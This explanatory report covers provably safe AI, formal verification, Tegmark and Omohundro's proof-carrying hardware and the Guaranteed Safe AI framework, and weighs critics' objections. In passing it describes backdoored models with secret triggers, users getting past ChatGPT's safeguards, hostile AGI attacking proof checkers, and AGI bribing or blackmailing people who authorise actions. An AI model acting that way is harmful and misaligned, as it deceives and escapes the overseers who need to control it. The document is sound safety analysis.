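# Provably safe AI systems and the role of human oversight in them

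## What a safety proof is and what people do around it

Provably safe AI is an approach to AI safety that bases trust in a system on a mathematical proof about its behaviour as well as on tests. It comes from formal methods, a branch of computer science in which people specify exactly what a program or circuit must do and then prove that it does so. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) reports that chip designers routinely use such techniques and that programmers have found bugs and security holes with them.

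AI systems are harder to prove safe than circuits, which have blueprints. A neural network consists of a great many trained numbers, and nobody wrote down its rules. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) nevertheless argue that AI in safety-critical roles should meet standards at least as strict as those for aircraft and nuclear plants. They believe tests alone cannot show that a system meets such standards, so above some level of risk, developers should supply a quantitative guarantee backed by a world model, a specification and a verifier. These terms have exact meanings, and a water tank can illustrate most of them.

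### Testing the tank and proving something about it

The tank holds 100 litres. It has an inlet, and an outlet through which people draw water. Once a minute, a controller reads the level. It opens the inlet only when the level is at most 90 litres, and then for one minute. The inlet delivers at most 8 litres a minute. The tank should not overflow.

One way to gain confidence in a system is to run it and watch. An engineer who runs it two hundred times without an overflow has learned how it behaved in those runs, but the next run may differ, and with AI systems it often does. Dalrymple and colleagues recall that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, yet users got round its safeguards within a day. They also point out that somebody can give a model a back door that responds only to a secret trigger, and that cryptography can make the trigger very hard to find.

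Tests can still support an estimate of how often a system fails. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without its test driver stepping in, Dalrymple and colleagues write, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles under the same conditions. This estimate is generous, since a car that fails once per million miles on average has a 37% chance of driving its first million without a failure. The conditions may also change. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that human drivers might become more aggressive around autonomous cars after getting used to them.

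Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a stated requirement in every case the model allows, not only those somebody tried. For the tank, the claim is that the level never exceeds 98 litres. The proof is by induction, which means showing that the claim is true at the start and that no single step can make it false.

1. At the start the tank contains at most 98 litres. (This is an assumption. An empty tank will do.)
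2. Suppose the level is at most 98 at some reading. If it is also at most 90, the controller may open the inlet, and at most 8 litres come in during the next minute. The level stays at or below 90 + 8 = 98.
3. If instead the level lies above 90, the inlet stays shut. No water comes in, so the level cannot rise, and it was at most 98 already.

So if the level is at or below 98 at the start of a minute, it stays at or below 98 throughout that minute. The two cases cover every possible history of the tank, including those no tester would think of.

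In the general procedure that Seshia and colleagues describe, a verification tool takes a model of the system, a model of its environment and a property, and returns "yes" if the property holds or "no" if it doesn't. A "no" usually comes with a counterexample, which is a run in which the property fails. Some tools support a "yes" with a certificate. Seshia and colleagues also apply the term "formal verification" to simulations used for best-effort searches for violations, but this report uses it only for proofs.

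The property, or specification, is a precise statement of what the system must or must not do. Here it is "the level never exceeds 100 litres", and the proof establishes it with two litres to spare. The environment model, called the world model in the AI safety literature, is the mathematical description of the system's surroundings on which a guarantee relies. For the tank, it assumes that water enters only through the inlet, that the inlet delivers at most 8 litres a minute and that the gauge is accurate. Textbooks write M ⊨ P for "the model M satisfies the property P". *Trustworthy AI* (2020) explains that verifiers often add an environment E to that formula to make their assumptions about the surroundings explicit.

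Because the world model says "at most", the proof still holds if the pump delivers 8 litres in one minute, 3 in the next and then nothing. Such a model is over-approximate, meaning that it allows more behaviour than may really occur. But a model can allow too much. If the engineer had written "at most 15 litres" to be on the safe side, the proof would have failed even though the pump can never overfill the tank. Seshia and colleagues expect this to be a serious problem for a car in rush-hour traffic. They say that it may be impossible even to list the relevant variables there, and that a very permissive model would produce so many false alarms that verification would be useless in practice.

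The verifier is the procedure that establishes that a system meets its specification relative to the world model. Pencil and paper were enough for the tank, but larger systems need software, and people need a reason to trust that software. The usual solution is a proof certificate, a record of the proof that a small independent program can check line by line. Checking a proof is mechanical, even when finding it is enormously hard. Dalrymple and colleagues say a few hundred lines of human-written code are enough for the checker, and they conclude that people need to understand only the checker, not the system or the proof. That is true for the logic of the proof, but the checker can't establish whether the specification and world model are the right ones.

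### How a guarantee fails while its proof stands

Suppose the fitter installed the wrong pump, one that delivers 12 litres a minute. When the level is at 90 litres, the controller opens the inlet, as its rule allows, and within a minute the 100-litre tank overflows by 2 litres. Every step of the proof is still correct, but the world model it relied on was false, because it assumed that the inlet delivers at most 8 litres a minute.

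Testing might not have caught this either. If a test starts with the outlet shut and the tank empty, the 12-litre pump raises the level in steps of 12 to 96, where the controller keeps the inlet shut, and the test passes. If it starts with 6 litres in the tank, the level reaches exactly 90, the inlet opens once more, and the tank overflows. The fault appears only when a reading is above 88 and no higher than 90.

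Even with the right pump back in place, the tank could run dry and leave people without water. The proof would still hold, because the specification was incomplete and didn't forbid an empty tank. The proof used only the fact that the inlet never opens when the tank holds more than 90 litres, so a controller that never opens the inlet at all also passes. A learning system told to save electricity under the same specification could well settle on keeping the inlet closed.

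To prove that the tank never runs dry, the engineer has to require the inlet to open whenever the level is at most 90, not just forbid it from opening above that level. She also has to assume that people draw at most, say, 5 litres a minute and that the open inlet always delivers at least 6. Then a tank that starts above 85 litres stays above 85. But the guarantee now depends on the mains supply and on how fast people draw water, neither of which mattered before. A fuller specification tends to need a larger world model, which contains more assumptions that could be wrong.

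The trusted base is everything that must be right for a proof to mean what it is supposed to mean. It includes the proof checker, the specification, the world model and the hardware. If the gauge sticks at 85, for example, the controller opens the inlet every minute and water overflows until someone notices. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have also defeated some formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of the hardware those systems ran on. A buyer therefore learns little from a claim that a system is "proven safe" without knowing what is in the trusted base and who checked it.

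A guarantee can include doubt about the world model as a probability. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε in each step, a property proven for n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If each step lasts a minute and ε is one in a million, this lower bound falls to about 0.59 over a year, which has 525,600 minutes. The true probability may be far higher, since a wrong model does not always lead to an overflow. Somebody has to estimate ε, because the proof does not supply it.

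### Probabilities, predictors and agents

The engineer who does not know which pump she has can still estimate how likely each one is. If one pump in ten from this supplier is the 12-litre model, her prior probabilities are 0.9 for the small pump and 0.1 for the large one. She attaches a cheap flow meter with a warning light. When the inlet is open, the light comes on in 80% of minutes with the large pump and, by mistake, in 5% of minutes with the small one. She opens the inlet at a safe level, and the light comes on.

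The large pump and a light have a joint probability of 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. The small pump and a light have 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045. One of the two has happened, so the probability of the large pump is now

0.08 / (0.08 + 0.045) = 0.64.

If the meter's errors are independent, a second light in the next minute raises the probability to about 0.97. These figures are the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities we get for hypotheses by updating their prior probabilities on the data.

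The posterior can guide the controller's actions. With the level at 90 litres and one light seen, opening the inlet carries a 64% risk of overflow if the large pump always delivers its full 12 litres. A guardrail is a component that estimates the risk of a proposed action and blocks the action if the risk is above a threshold. With a threshold of 1%, it would keep the inlet shut. Sometimes a simple rule makes the risk estimate unnecessary. A controller that opens the inlet only at 88 litres or below cannot overfill the tank with either pump.

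For richer questions, the hypotheses are whole theories of how the world works, and the posterior is written P(T | D), the probability of theory T given data D. Dalrymple and colleagues see it as a remedy for machine learning's tendency to be confidently wrong in new situations. They concede that the exact calculation is usually infeasible, and they hope to approximate it with large neural networks. Another problem is that the true hypothesis may not be on the list. In the tank example, if the fitter installed a 20-litre pump and neither of the engineer's two hypotheses allows for it, no amount of data will lead her to the right answer.

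The kind of system that does the estimating also matters. An agent chooses outputs to bring about outcomes. Even a simple program is an agent if it tries out valve settings in simulation and picks the one that keeps the tank fullest. A non-agentic predictor is meant only to estimate what is true or likely, without choosing its answers for their effects. For example, it might estimate the probability of an overflow if the inlet opens now.

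The number will still have effects. An operator who reads "90% chance of an empty tank by midnight" stays late and fills it. A predictor differs from an agent in that such effects play no part in how it selects its answer. If a program reported 90% because that figure keeps the operator at work, it would be an agent, even if its output looked like a forecast. The two therefore can't be told apart by their output alone. A predictor also becomes part of an agent when somebody asks it for the best valve setting and connects its answer to the valve. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has proposed using a predictor without goals, called Scientist AI, to oversee AI agents.

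### Three things people do

Human oversight is what people do to keep a system acceptable, and it covers very different jobs. A person can approve each action before it happens, monitor the system with the power to stop it, or write and audit the specifications that others verify it against. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) lists three labels from an expert group that the European Commission appointed: human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and human-in-command. In-the-loop corresponds roughly to approval and on-the-loop to monitoring. In-command is more about who decides whether to use the system at all. Work on specifications therefore has no label of its own, although a proof depends on it more than on anything else.

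With approval, the controller asks and an operator presses a button before the inlet opens. At one reading a minute, that can mean 1,440 requests a day, and few people will give the last as much attention as the first. Approval also relies on the world model. An operator who assumes an 8-litre pump will look at a level of 90, do the same sum as in the proof, and approve the request.

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, has one clear case of this. An organisation that uses remote biometric identification may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Paragraph 5 of the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page contains this rule. It also exempts police, migration, border and asylum authorities, who are a good part of the likely users, where the check is considered disproportionate under the law.

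The rest of Article 14 makes monitoring with the power to stop a legal requirement for "high-risk" systems. According to the European Commission's *AI Act* overview, these include AI safety components in critical infrastructure whose failure could endanger people's life and health. Providers must design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, spot anomalies, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse that output. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, and to halt the system in a safe state with a "stop" button or something similar.

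Two of those requirements are harder to meet than they look. One is noticing trouble in time. With the wrong pump and a level of 90, the tank overflows 50 seconds after the inlet opens. An operator who watches only the level sees nothing that contradicts the proof until the level passes 98, 10 seconds before the overflow. If she watched the flow instead, she could see the discrepancy from the start. For AI systems, Seshia and colleagues likewise recommend identifying assumptions that are sufficient for the guarantee and that the system can check efficiently while it runs.

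The other difficulty is defining the "safe state". Shutting the inlet keeps the tank from overflowing, but the tank can then run dry, and if it supplies a hospital, that may well be worse than an overflow. Somebody has to specify beforehand what counts as safe, and reacting faster does not remove that need.

Article 14 does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI", postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring and critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety legislation, such as medical devices and lifts. The reasons given in the recitals are delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) stresses that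 the new dates are fixed, whether or not the standards are ready. Systems already on the market before the relevant date come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such changes.

The remaining work is on specifications and world models. For the tank, a careful person could settle the few open questions in an afternoon: whether anyone has read the plate on the pump, whether an empty tank matters, and who tests the gauge. Other cases are much harder. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on countless facts about the person and the world, and people disagree about the borderline cases. A measurable proxy for harm may track it well in ordinary use but stop tracking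 it once a capable system optimises against the proxy. They want the acceptable level of risk to come, ideally, from collective deliberation, so setting it is a political task as well as a technical one.

Seshia and colleagues suggest reducing the problem by specifying the whole system rather than its learned parts. Nobody knows how to define "recognises a pedestrian" mathematically, but "keeps a minimum distance from every object while moving" is straightforward to define. This helps where the harm is physical and easy to measure, but it helps much less with a chatbot.

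Anyone who meets a claim of provable safety can put four questions to it:

- What exactly is guaranteed?
- On which assumptions?
- What has anyone built or measured?
- What do people still have to do?

The first two questions have good answers for the tank. The third can't be answered because the tank exists only on paper. For the fourth, someone should inspect the pump.

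## Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal to run only machines that carry proofs

For the water tank, an engineer wrote both the controller and its proof. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose leaving both jobs to an AI that nobody has to trust, and building computers that run only programs with valid proofs. Max Tegmark is a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Steve Omohundro is a computer scientist at Beneficial AI Research in Palo Alto. They are concerned with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. They assume that some of these systems will be hostile, or will work for hostile people, and will find any weakness.

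If so, it isn't enough for a developer to train a model to behave well, because others can retrain it. Tegmark and Omohundro recall that Meta gave academics access to a language model and that its weights, the trained numbers that make up the network, leaked within a week. A hacker turned another open model into "Chaos-GPT" and gave it the goal of destroying humanity. Tegmark and Omohundro would therefore build the safeguard into the machines that every model has to run on.

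### Checking code from a source nobody trusts

The idea comes from operating systems. *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) describes a way to run untrusted programs in the kernel, the core of an operating system, where a faulty program can damage everything else. The kernel publishes a safety policy, and anyone who wants to run a program there must supply a formal proof that the program obeys it. The kernel checks the proof before running the program. Necula and Lee called this proof-carrying code. Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* extends the method to any host computer and notes that the host needs neither cryptography nor an outside authority, since it no longer matters who wrote the program.

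Tegmark and Omohundro put an AI in the stranger's place. For the tank, their procedure would look like this:

1. People write the specification (the level never exceeds 98 litres) and the world model.
2. An AI searches for a control program and for a proof that the program meets the specification. It may use any method it likes.
3. A small checker, which people wrote, goes through the proof line by line and confirms that it concerns this very program.
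4. If every line follows from the axioms or from earlier lines, the hardware runs the program. If not, it refuses.

If the AI hides an instruction to open the inlet at 3 a.m. whatever the level, the proof has to cover a reading of 97 litres at 3 a.m., after which the level can rise to 105. No valid argument shows that 105 is at most 98, so at least one line of the proof must fail the check. A more intelligent AI would do no better, because passing the check requires a valid proof and being more persuasive doesn't help.

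The number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with proof length, while the time needed to check one grows only in proportion to its length. Tegmark and Omohundro expect AI to speed up the search by splitting a proof into parts. For example, a proof that consists of 40 yes-or-no choices has about a trillion candidates. Splitting it into two independent halves of 20 choices each reduces the total to about two million.

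The proof checker has to be short (Tegmark and Omohundro cite one with 300 lines of Python) because a hostile AI would attack it. If a bug let through a single contradiction, the AI could use it to prove anything, including that any program is safe. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore allow AI to write the program and the proof but never the checker.

### Hardware that says no

A proof checker achieves little if people can run the program on a computer without one. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore call for "provably compliant hardware", devices that provably meet a formal specification, such as a graphics processor (the kind of chip that runs most AI) that cannot execute code without a proof. They extend this to physical actions with "provable contracts", in which secure hardware in a drone or a DNA synthesiser checks that an action complies with a specification before the device carries it out.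 "Meta-contracts" set out how people may change the contracts, for instance by a vote.

They apply the scheme to a hypothetical terrorist group that uses AI to design a virus, orders the DNA from a laboratory and spreads the virus with drones. The design program would not produce the virus without a proof of safety, the processors would not run an uncertified design program, the synthesiser would not make the DNA, and the drones would not take off. The group would have to defeat all of these barriers. Their list of things to secure starts with nuclear weapons and biohazard laboratories, followed by AI chips and the factories that make them.

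The hardware could also limit AI that has already passed the check. It could stop running a program after an expiry date or outside a permitted area. It could require a steady supply of short-lived cryptographic tokens, so that whoever issues them could shut down every system that depends on them by ceasing to issue them. This would allow human oversight, provided that somebody monitors the systems and knows when to shut them down.

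Most of this hardware does not exist. Tegmark and Omohundro list tamper detection, reliable sensors and chips that inspectors can examine among the unsolved problems. They describe an attack in which a manufacturer hides a tiny capacitor in a chip, and a rare instruction charges it until it opens a back door. A device can erase its cryptographic keys when it senses tampering, but an attacker could then disable the device just by tampering with it. The rule would also have to apply worldwide, and people could evade it by using older chips without a checker for as long as those chips worked.

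### From a trained network to a program

Most large neural networks would fail the check. Tegmark and Omohundro call the inner workings of language models "far too messy" for easy formal verification, and they don't expect powerful deployed systems to be neural networks. Neural networks would instead be used to discover how to do a task, and ordinary verified code would then perform it.

Tegmark and Omohundro argue that their proposal need not reduce performance, because the strength of neural networks is that they learn well. During training, an algorithm can calculate how a slight change in each of the network's numbers would affect the error, and use this to improve the network step by step. Ordinary programs can't be improved this way, because changing one character usually breaks the program. But once training is over, the network is only one way of carrying out a computation, and other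 programs may be able to carry out the same one.

There are two ways to extract the program from the network. The network can write it, much as a physicist can write down the laws of motion without knowing how her own brain catches a ball. Tegmark and Omohundro worry that this may take AGI-level intelligence, which some researchers think would be too late. Alternatively, another AI can examine the network's internal numbers and reconstruct the algorithm they implement. This automates mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks work inside. As a benchmark, Tegmark and Omohundro suggest training a network to sort lists and then recovering the sorting algorithm from it.

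Sorting is an easy case because people already know short programs for it. Nobody yet knows whether a program for giving medical advice can be short and orderly enough to verify, and Tegmark and Omohundro's claim about performance depends on the answer. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) conjectures that the share of a network's knowledge that can be extracted grows with its intelligence, which would help the proposal greatly if true.

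Tegmark and Omohundro also mention a less demanding arrangement, in which the network stays as it is but must supply a safety proof for each action it recommends. Nobody then needs to understand the network, though the proof still depends on the world model and the specification.

### What stays with people

Tegmark and Omohundro divide the work into four tasks: discovering the algorithm, writing the specification, generating the code and proving that it complies. Humans remain responsible only for the specification, and Tegmark and Omohundro want AGI to help them make sure it is complete. This help is riskier than help with the proof, because no checker would catch a bad specification.

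Tegmark and Omohundro would start with requirements that are easy to state, such as that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials, and leave those that are harder to state, such as not driving humanity extinct, for later. For AI that could do harm, they have in mind something like drug regulation. Society would agree on safety standards and developers would have to show that their systems meet them, but unlike with drugs, the hardware would enforce the standards automatically.

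Tegmark and Omohundro intend people to have a much smaller role in approving individual actions, because they expect AGI to be able to persuade, bribe or blackmail the few people who can authorise something catastrophic. As an example of how people handle such authority, they cite the code against unauthorised launches of US nuclear missiles, which was "00000000" for 15 years. People would instead write the contracts and the rules for changing them, and decide who issues the tokens. A small group that controlled this work would be just as tempting a target.

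### Dickson's case against proofs about the physical world

*Provably safe systems* applies "provable" to physical events as well as software. Tegmark and Omohundro write that breaking a provable contract would be physically impossible. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson (2024) thinks proofs cannot guarantee this in the near term. His basic objection is that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete symbolic rules from which to derive what a machine will do.

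Dickson's example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a verification tool called PropCheck to rule out certain failures caused by faults in the onboard software. They did not prove that the rover would land safely, or that no transistor would fail during the descent. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and an analysis he cites attributes roughly 20% of the failure risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate from 50% to about 40%. Engineers working on self-driving cars likewise prove useful things about their models of the road, but they have not proved that any car won't crash.

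*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel on a related problem, that a safety proof based on current physics could lose its relevance when physicists next revise their theories. This seems less serious for ordinary machines, since Newton's mechanics remained accurate enough for designing bridges after Einstein replaced it. A proof is more likely to go wrong because of the model an engineer uses for a pump or a lock, which is much cruder than fundamental physics.

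DNA is a harder case. Dickson argues that precisely predicting whether a new virus harms people would require simulating it in a human body over several years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations of its kind covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, deliberately minimal cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Developers of a chatbot that must not misinform would not even know whose mind to model, since anyone might read the answer.

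The simulation would also need starting data. Dickson cites a Google project that took years to map about a millionth of a human brain. It produced 1.4 million gigabytes of data, which people still had to correct by hand.

Proofs do not always need so much detail. The tank proof did not simulate the water, and its only assumption about the starting state was that the level was at most 98 litres. A commenter on Dickson's article similarly objects that he attacks a much larger claim than the one proposed. The proposal was to build synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens, not to prove arbitrary DNA harmless. If a biosafety board draws up a list of permitted sequences, the machine only has to check each order against it. *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars* defends such narrow claims more generally. It accepts that verified code won't stop a con artist from talking an employee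 out of a password, but argues that this is no reason to treat securing code and preventing such deception as one problem.

The reply is right about the synthesiser, but it leaves the board to make the biological judgments that the proof omits. A list of forbidden pathogens misses new ones, and a list of permitted sequences stops researchers from making anything new until someone has judged it safe. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who turned down an offer to co-author *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, sets its supporters an exercise in the comments on Goldhaber (2024), *Provably Safe AI*: write a specification for a biology laboratory that blocks unsafe outcomes without blocking legitimate research. In his talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he estimates that a general proof would require about "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Supporters take his criticism seriously, and *In response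 to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* lists his talk and Dickson's article as the two most substantive critiques its author knows of.

Martinez Suñe also objects to Dickson's claim that advocates mostly promise failure rates of zero, because the specification in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* can instead set a limit on the probability of harm. The objection is fair for that paper, but Dickson's description fits Tegmark and Omohundro's main argument, which relies on harm being impossible. They do also list proofs of bounds on probability as a research problem.

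### Waiting for better tools, and a lock

Dickson doubts that AI will be able to do the modelling in time. He defines AGI as roughly equal to a human expert, and human experts have already spent millions of hours on physics, biology and brain mapping without coming close to what the proofs would need. He expects major help only from superintelligent AI, which the proofs are supposed to make safe. He does accept that AI will help find proofs. Tegmark has since reported progress on that part, with AI producing verified code 82% of the time in Dafny, a programming language built for verification.

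Ben Goldhaber's post, which summarises discussions with Omohundro and came out ten days before Dickson's article, takes the opposite view of what to do while the tools are immature. Goldhaber advises against large efforts to build systems with today's tools and recommends preparing for better ones. The post lists 14 projects, including reusable libraries of specifications, formal models of mechanical engineering, tamper-evident sensors and small demonstration networks. Goldhaber expects that, with these in place, AI might produce in an afternoon a verified control system that would now take a team a year.

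Dickson's remaining argument would apply even if the models were perfect. Someone who receives a DNA synthesiser with a proof still has to know that the proof describes this particular machine, with these wires and no back door. Inspectors might have to take the machine apart to find out, and they would have to inspect it repeatedly. The user of an online chatbot cannot inspect it at all and has no way to tell whether it is the system described in the proof. Tegmark and Omohundro's answer is hardware that detects tampering and provides cryptographic evidence of its own integrity. If this works, fewer inspections are needed, but people still have to check the factory and the sensors.

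One of Goldhaber's projects would test much of this on a mechanical lock that can be proven impossible to pick. A lock has few parts, and engineers understand them well, but it still raises the problem of specification. One reader asked whether an electronic key that senses pressure and adjusts its shape would count as a pick. Omohundro answered that any security claim is relative to a specified class of attackers. Another commenter warned from experience in cryptography that proofs of security have often turned out to be wrong, or to rest on a wrong definition of "secure", even after decades of research.

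In the discussion of Goldhaber's post, Hatfield-Dodds bet $10,000 against $1,000 that the lock would not succeed. He wins at the end of 2026 if there is no formally verified design, if the proof doesn't cover mechanical picking, or if fewer than three consistent copies exist. Otherwise experts have until the end of 2027 to pick it. The design must be public and allow at least a thousand different keys. At these odds, the person who took the bet breaks even if the lock has about a 9% chance of success. That person later put the chance below 10%, because no relevant project had started in six months. This lack of attempts leaves open whether such a lock is possible.

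### What the theorems rule out

Tegmark and Omohundro claim that their proposal is the only path to controllable AGI. They cite Gödel's completeness theorem, by which a statement true in every model of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. They conclude that, because computers have finitely many states, a safety property that has no proof can be violated, and that a powerful AI may find a way to do it.

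This is correct for a completely described finite machine, because one could in principle list all its states. But a single kilobyte of memory has 2^8192 possible states, a number with 2,467 digits, so a proof may exist that nobody will ever find. A proof can also be missing because the world model allows too much, like the one with the 15-litre pump. The theorem therefore does not show that a system without a known proof is unsafe.

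Others cite theorems against the whole project. In *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, Haider counts incompleteness and incomputability among five obstacles to complete control of AI. She defines complete control as full predictability and total adherence to safety requirements. But a safety proof does not need full predictability. It can show that the level in the tank will be at most 98 litres at noon, even though nobody can predict the exact level.

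The best-known result of this kind is Rice's theorem. It states that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program has a given property, provided that the property concerns what programs do rather than how they are written, and that some programs have it and others lack it. For example, suppose "safe" means that a program never prints "launch", and that an algorithm could always tell whether a program is safe. For any program Q that prints nothing, we could write a new program that runs Q and prints "launch" if Q ever finishes. The new program is safe exactly when Q runs forever, so the algorithm would reveal whether Q finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every program.

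Proof-carrying code does not need such an algorithm. The checker accepts programs that come with a valid proof and rejects all others, including safe ones whose proof nobody has found. The AI can then write another program that is easier to prove safe, just as an engineer can choose a simple rule for the inlet. The drawback is that people lose the use of many harmless programs. A commenter on Goldhaber's post thinks that demanding proofs for every potentially dangerous use would be "cripplingly uncompetitive". This is a serious objection, but it is economic and does not depend on Rice's theorem.

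Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, claims a limit for individual actions as well. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A million zeros have a low complexity, while the results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have a high one. Munawar Hasan encodes an AI system's input, its output and the policy it should follow as one string x, and writes P(x) if the output complies. His theorem concerns any sound formal system (one that proves only true statements) whose proofs a program can list. Once n is large enough, such a system cannot prove any statement of the form

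P(x) and K(x) > n.

Suppose the system could prove, for arbitrarily large n, that printing some string x takes a program of more than n bits. A program could then go through all proofs until it found one of such a statement for n = 1,000,000, and print the x in it. If this program took 10,000 bits, plus about 20 to write down n, then about 10,020 bits would be enough to print a string that the system had proven to need more than a million. The system would have proven something false, which contradicts the assumption that it is sound.

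The argument is valid, but it does not depend on the policy. It works just as well if P(x) means "x contains a zero", because the system cannot prove that x is complex. Gregory Chaitin showed this in 1974, as Hasan acknowledges. Hasan's conclusion that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant cases above a given complexity does not follow. A record of the tank might contain the level, the command to the inlet and a million random digits of sensor noise. If the policy is that the inlet stays shut above 90 litres, a verifier only has to read the level and the command, so it can certify every compliant record, however complex the noise.

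Hasan recommends attaching a proof to each output, which is close to what Tegmark and Omohundro want. His definition counts a case as certified if any proof of it exists, so attaching proofs could not help a case that has none. Simple policies like the one for the inlet have no such cases, but they can occur when a policy covers everything that may happen after an action, without a time limit. The AI then has to propose a different action, and people have to decide beforehand what the machine should do if the AI cannot find a provable one in time.

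## The Guaranteed Safe AI framework

Tegmark and Omohundro wanted proofs that harm is impossible. Eight months later, they and 15 other researchers, including Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, asked for a proven limit on the probability of harm, which is easier to obtain. Their paper, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al.), defines a family of approaches that includes Tegmark and Omohundro's machines as well as plans by Bengio and Russell.

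A system belongs to the Guaranteed Safe AI family if it has a quantitative safety guarantee that meets three conditions. The specification expresses how much risk society accepts. The verifier shows that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. The world model covers every future effect of the system that matters to the specification, if feasible by including too many possible outcomes rather than too few.

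### From three parts to one number

In its strict form, the guarantee reads:

For every behaviour of the world that M allows, the probability that π violates φ is at most ε.

Here π is the system's policy, the rule it uses to choose its next action from what it has observed and done so far, and φ is the specification. M is the world model, which takes the current state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what may happen next. It returns a set because some probabilities aren't known exactly. For example, nobody knows the exact probability that a particular pump will fail on a given day. The set can contain every probability up to some limit, and the verifier has to use the worst of them.

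Suppose the pump on the water tank delivers at most 8 litres in a normal minute but occasionally surges to 12. The engineer doesn't know how often, but she has good reason to think that the probability of a surge is at most one in a billion in any minute. M then contains every surge probability from zero to one in a billion, and φ is "no overflow in a run of 1,000 minutes". As long as there is no surge, the earlier proof applies and the level stays at or below 98 litres. An overflow therefore requires at least one surge, and the probability of that is at most

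1,000 × 0.000000001 = 0.000001.

So ε is one in a million. The bound holds even if surges come in clusters, because the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities.

Dalrymple and colleagues need a world model because they want guarantees about outcomes. One can prove that a program sends no open command when the reading is above 90 without knowing anything about pumps, but proving that the tank does not overflow requires a model of the physical system. The controller π can remain a black box, because the guarantee does not depend on how someone produced it, provided that the verifier can establish the bound.

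The framework's definition also allows weaker guarantees. One is an estimate of risk that approaches the right value with more computing time but may be too low at any given moment. This is meant for cases where nobody can find a proof or formally define the behaviour they want, which probably include many of the cases that people worry about most.

### Levels of rigour

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each of the three parts by how much safety it would provide if it could be built. The scales have different numbers of levels.

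| Level | World model | Specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions stay hidden in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | A pool of human judges | Improvised tests |
| 2 | Machine-learned causal models, tested against models that people wrote | Ordinary language, which a black-box AI interprets | A standard set of tests |
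| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Hand-written rules for properties that are fairly easy to formalise | Random variations on test templates |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they soundly simplify the laws of physics | Logical rules in which neural networks recognise some of the concepts | An automated search for failures that sees only inputs and outputs |
| 5 | None, because the specification holds in every possible world | Rules that AI composed from parts, all of which people audited | An automated search that also uses the system's internal states |
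| 6 | | Hand-written rules for comprehensive safety | A search that would cover every input if it ran for ever |
| 7 | | Everything people might want, in every context | A search with the same eventual coverage that starts where failures are likely |
| 8 | | | A search with a known limit on what it has missed so far |
| 9 | | | A proven upper bound on the probability of failure |
| 10 | | | A proven bound with a proof short enough for people to read |

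An ordinary chatbot is at the bottom of the scale for world models because its developers never wrote down how its answers affect anyone. In the middle, a language model might write a program that describes how a disease spreads, and epidemiologists might then audit all of it. The rule about the open command is at the top because it holds in any world. The top level is of limited use because few statements about outcomes are true in every possible world. Dalrymple and colleagues place models that engineers write by hand, like those for aircraft controllers, at Level 4 or 5. This seems generous, because engineers don't normally prove that such models follow from the laws of physics.

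A share-trading program with no stated limits has a Level 0 specification. "The car never hits a pedestrian" is at Level 4 if it uses a neural network to define "pedestrian". Nobody knows how to write a Level 7 specification, which would determine whether a household robot should bring its owner a fourth glass of wine.

On the verifier scale, a developer's assurance that a model "seems fine" is at Level 0. A tool that searches for failures by varying a network's input and monitoring its internal signals is at Level 5. The induction proof for the tank is at Level 10. Dalrymple and colleagues require at least Level 8 for strong guarantees, although their definition also allows the open-ended searches of Levels 6 and 7. They consider Level 9 sufficient for formal proofs, because a small program can check a proof that no human could read.

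A single system can mix levels, for instance with a rigorous model of its sensors and a looser one of the people around it. But a high level on one scale doesn't make up for a low level on another. If the world model is a black-box simulator, even a flawless proof only establishes how the system behaves in that simulator.

### Why the world model dominates

Let δ be the probability that the world model does not cover reality. If the model does cover reality, the probability of a violation is at most ε. If it doesn't, the proof provides no information, so a cautious engineer has to assume the worst. Together:

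probability of a violation ≤ (1 − δ) × ε + δ.

For the tank, ε was one in a million. If there is a 1% chance that the fitter installed the wrong pump, the overall bound is

0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 = 0.01000099,

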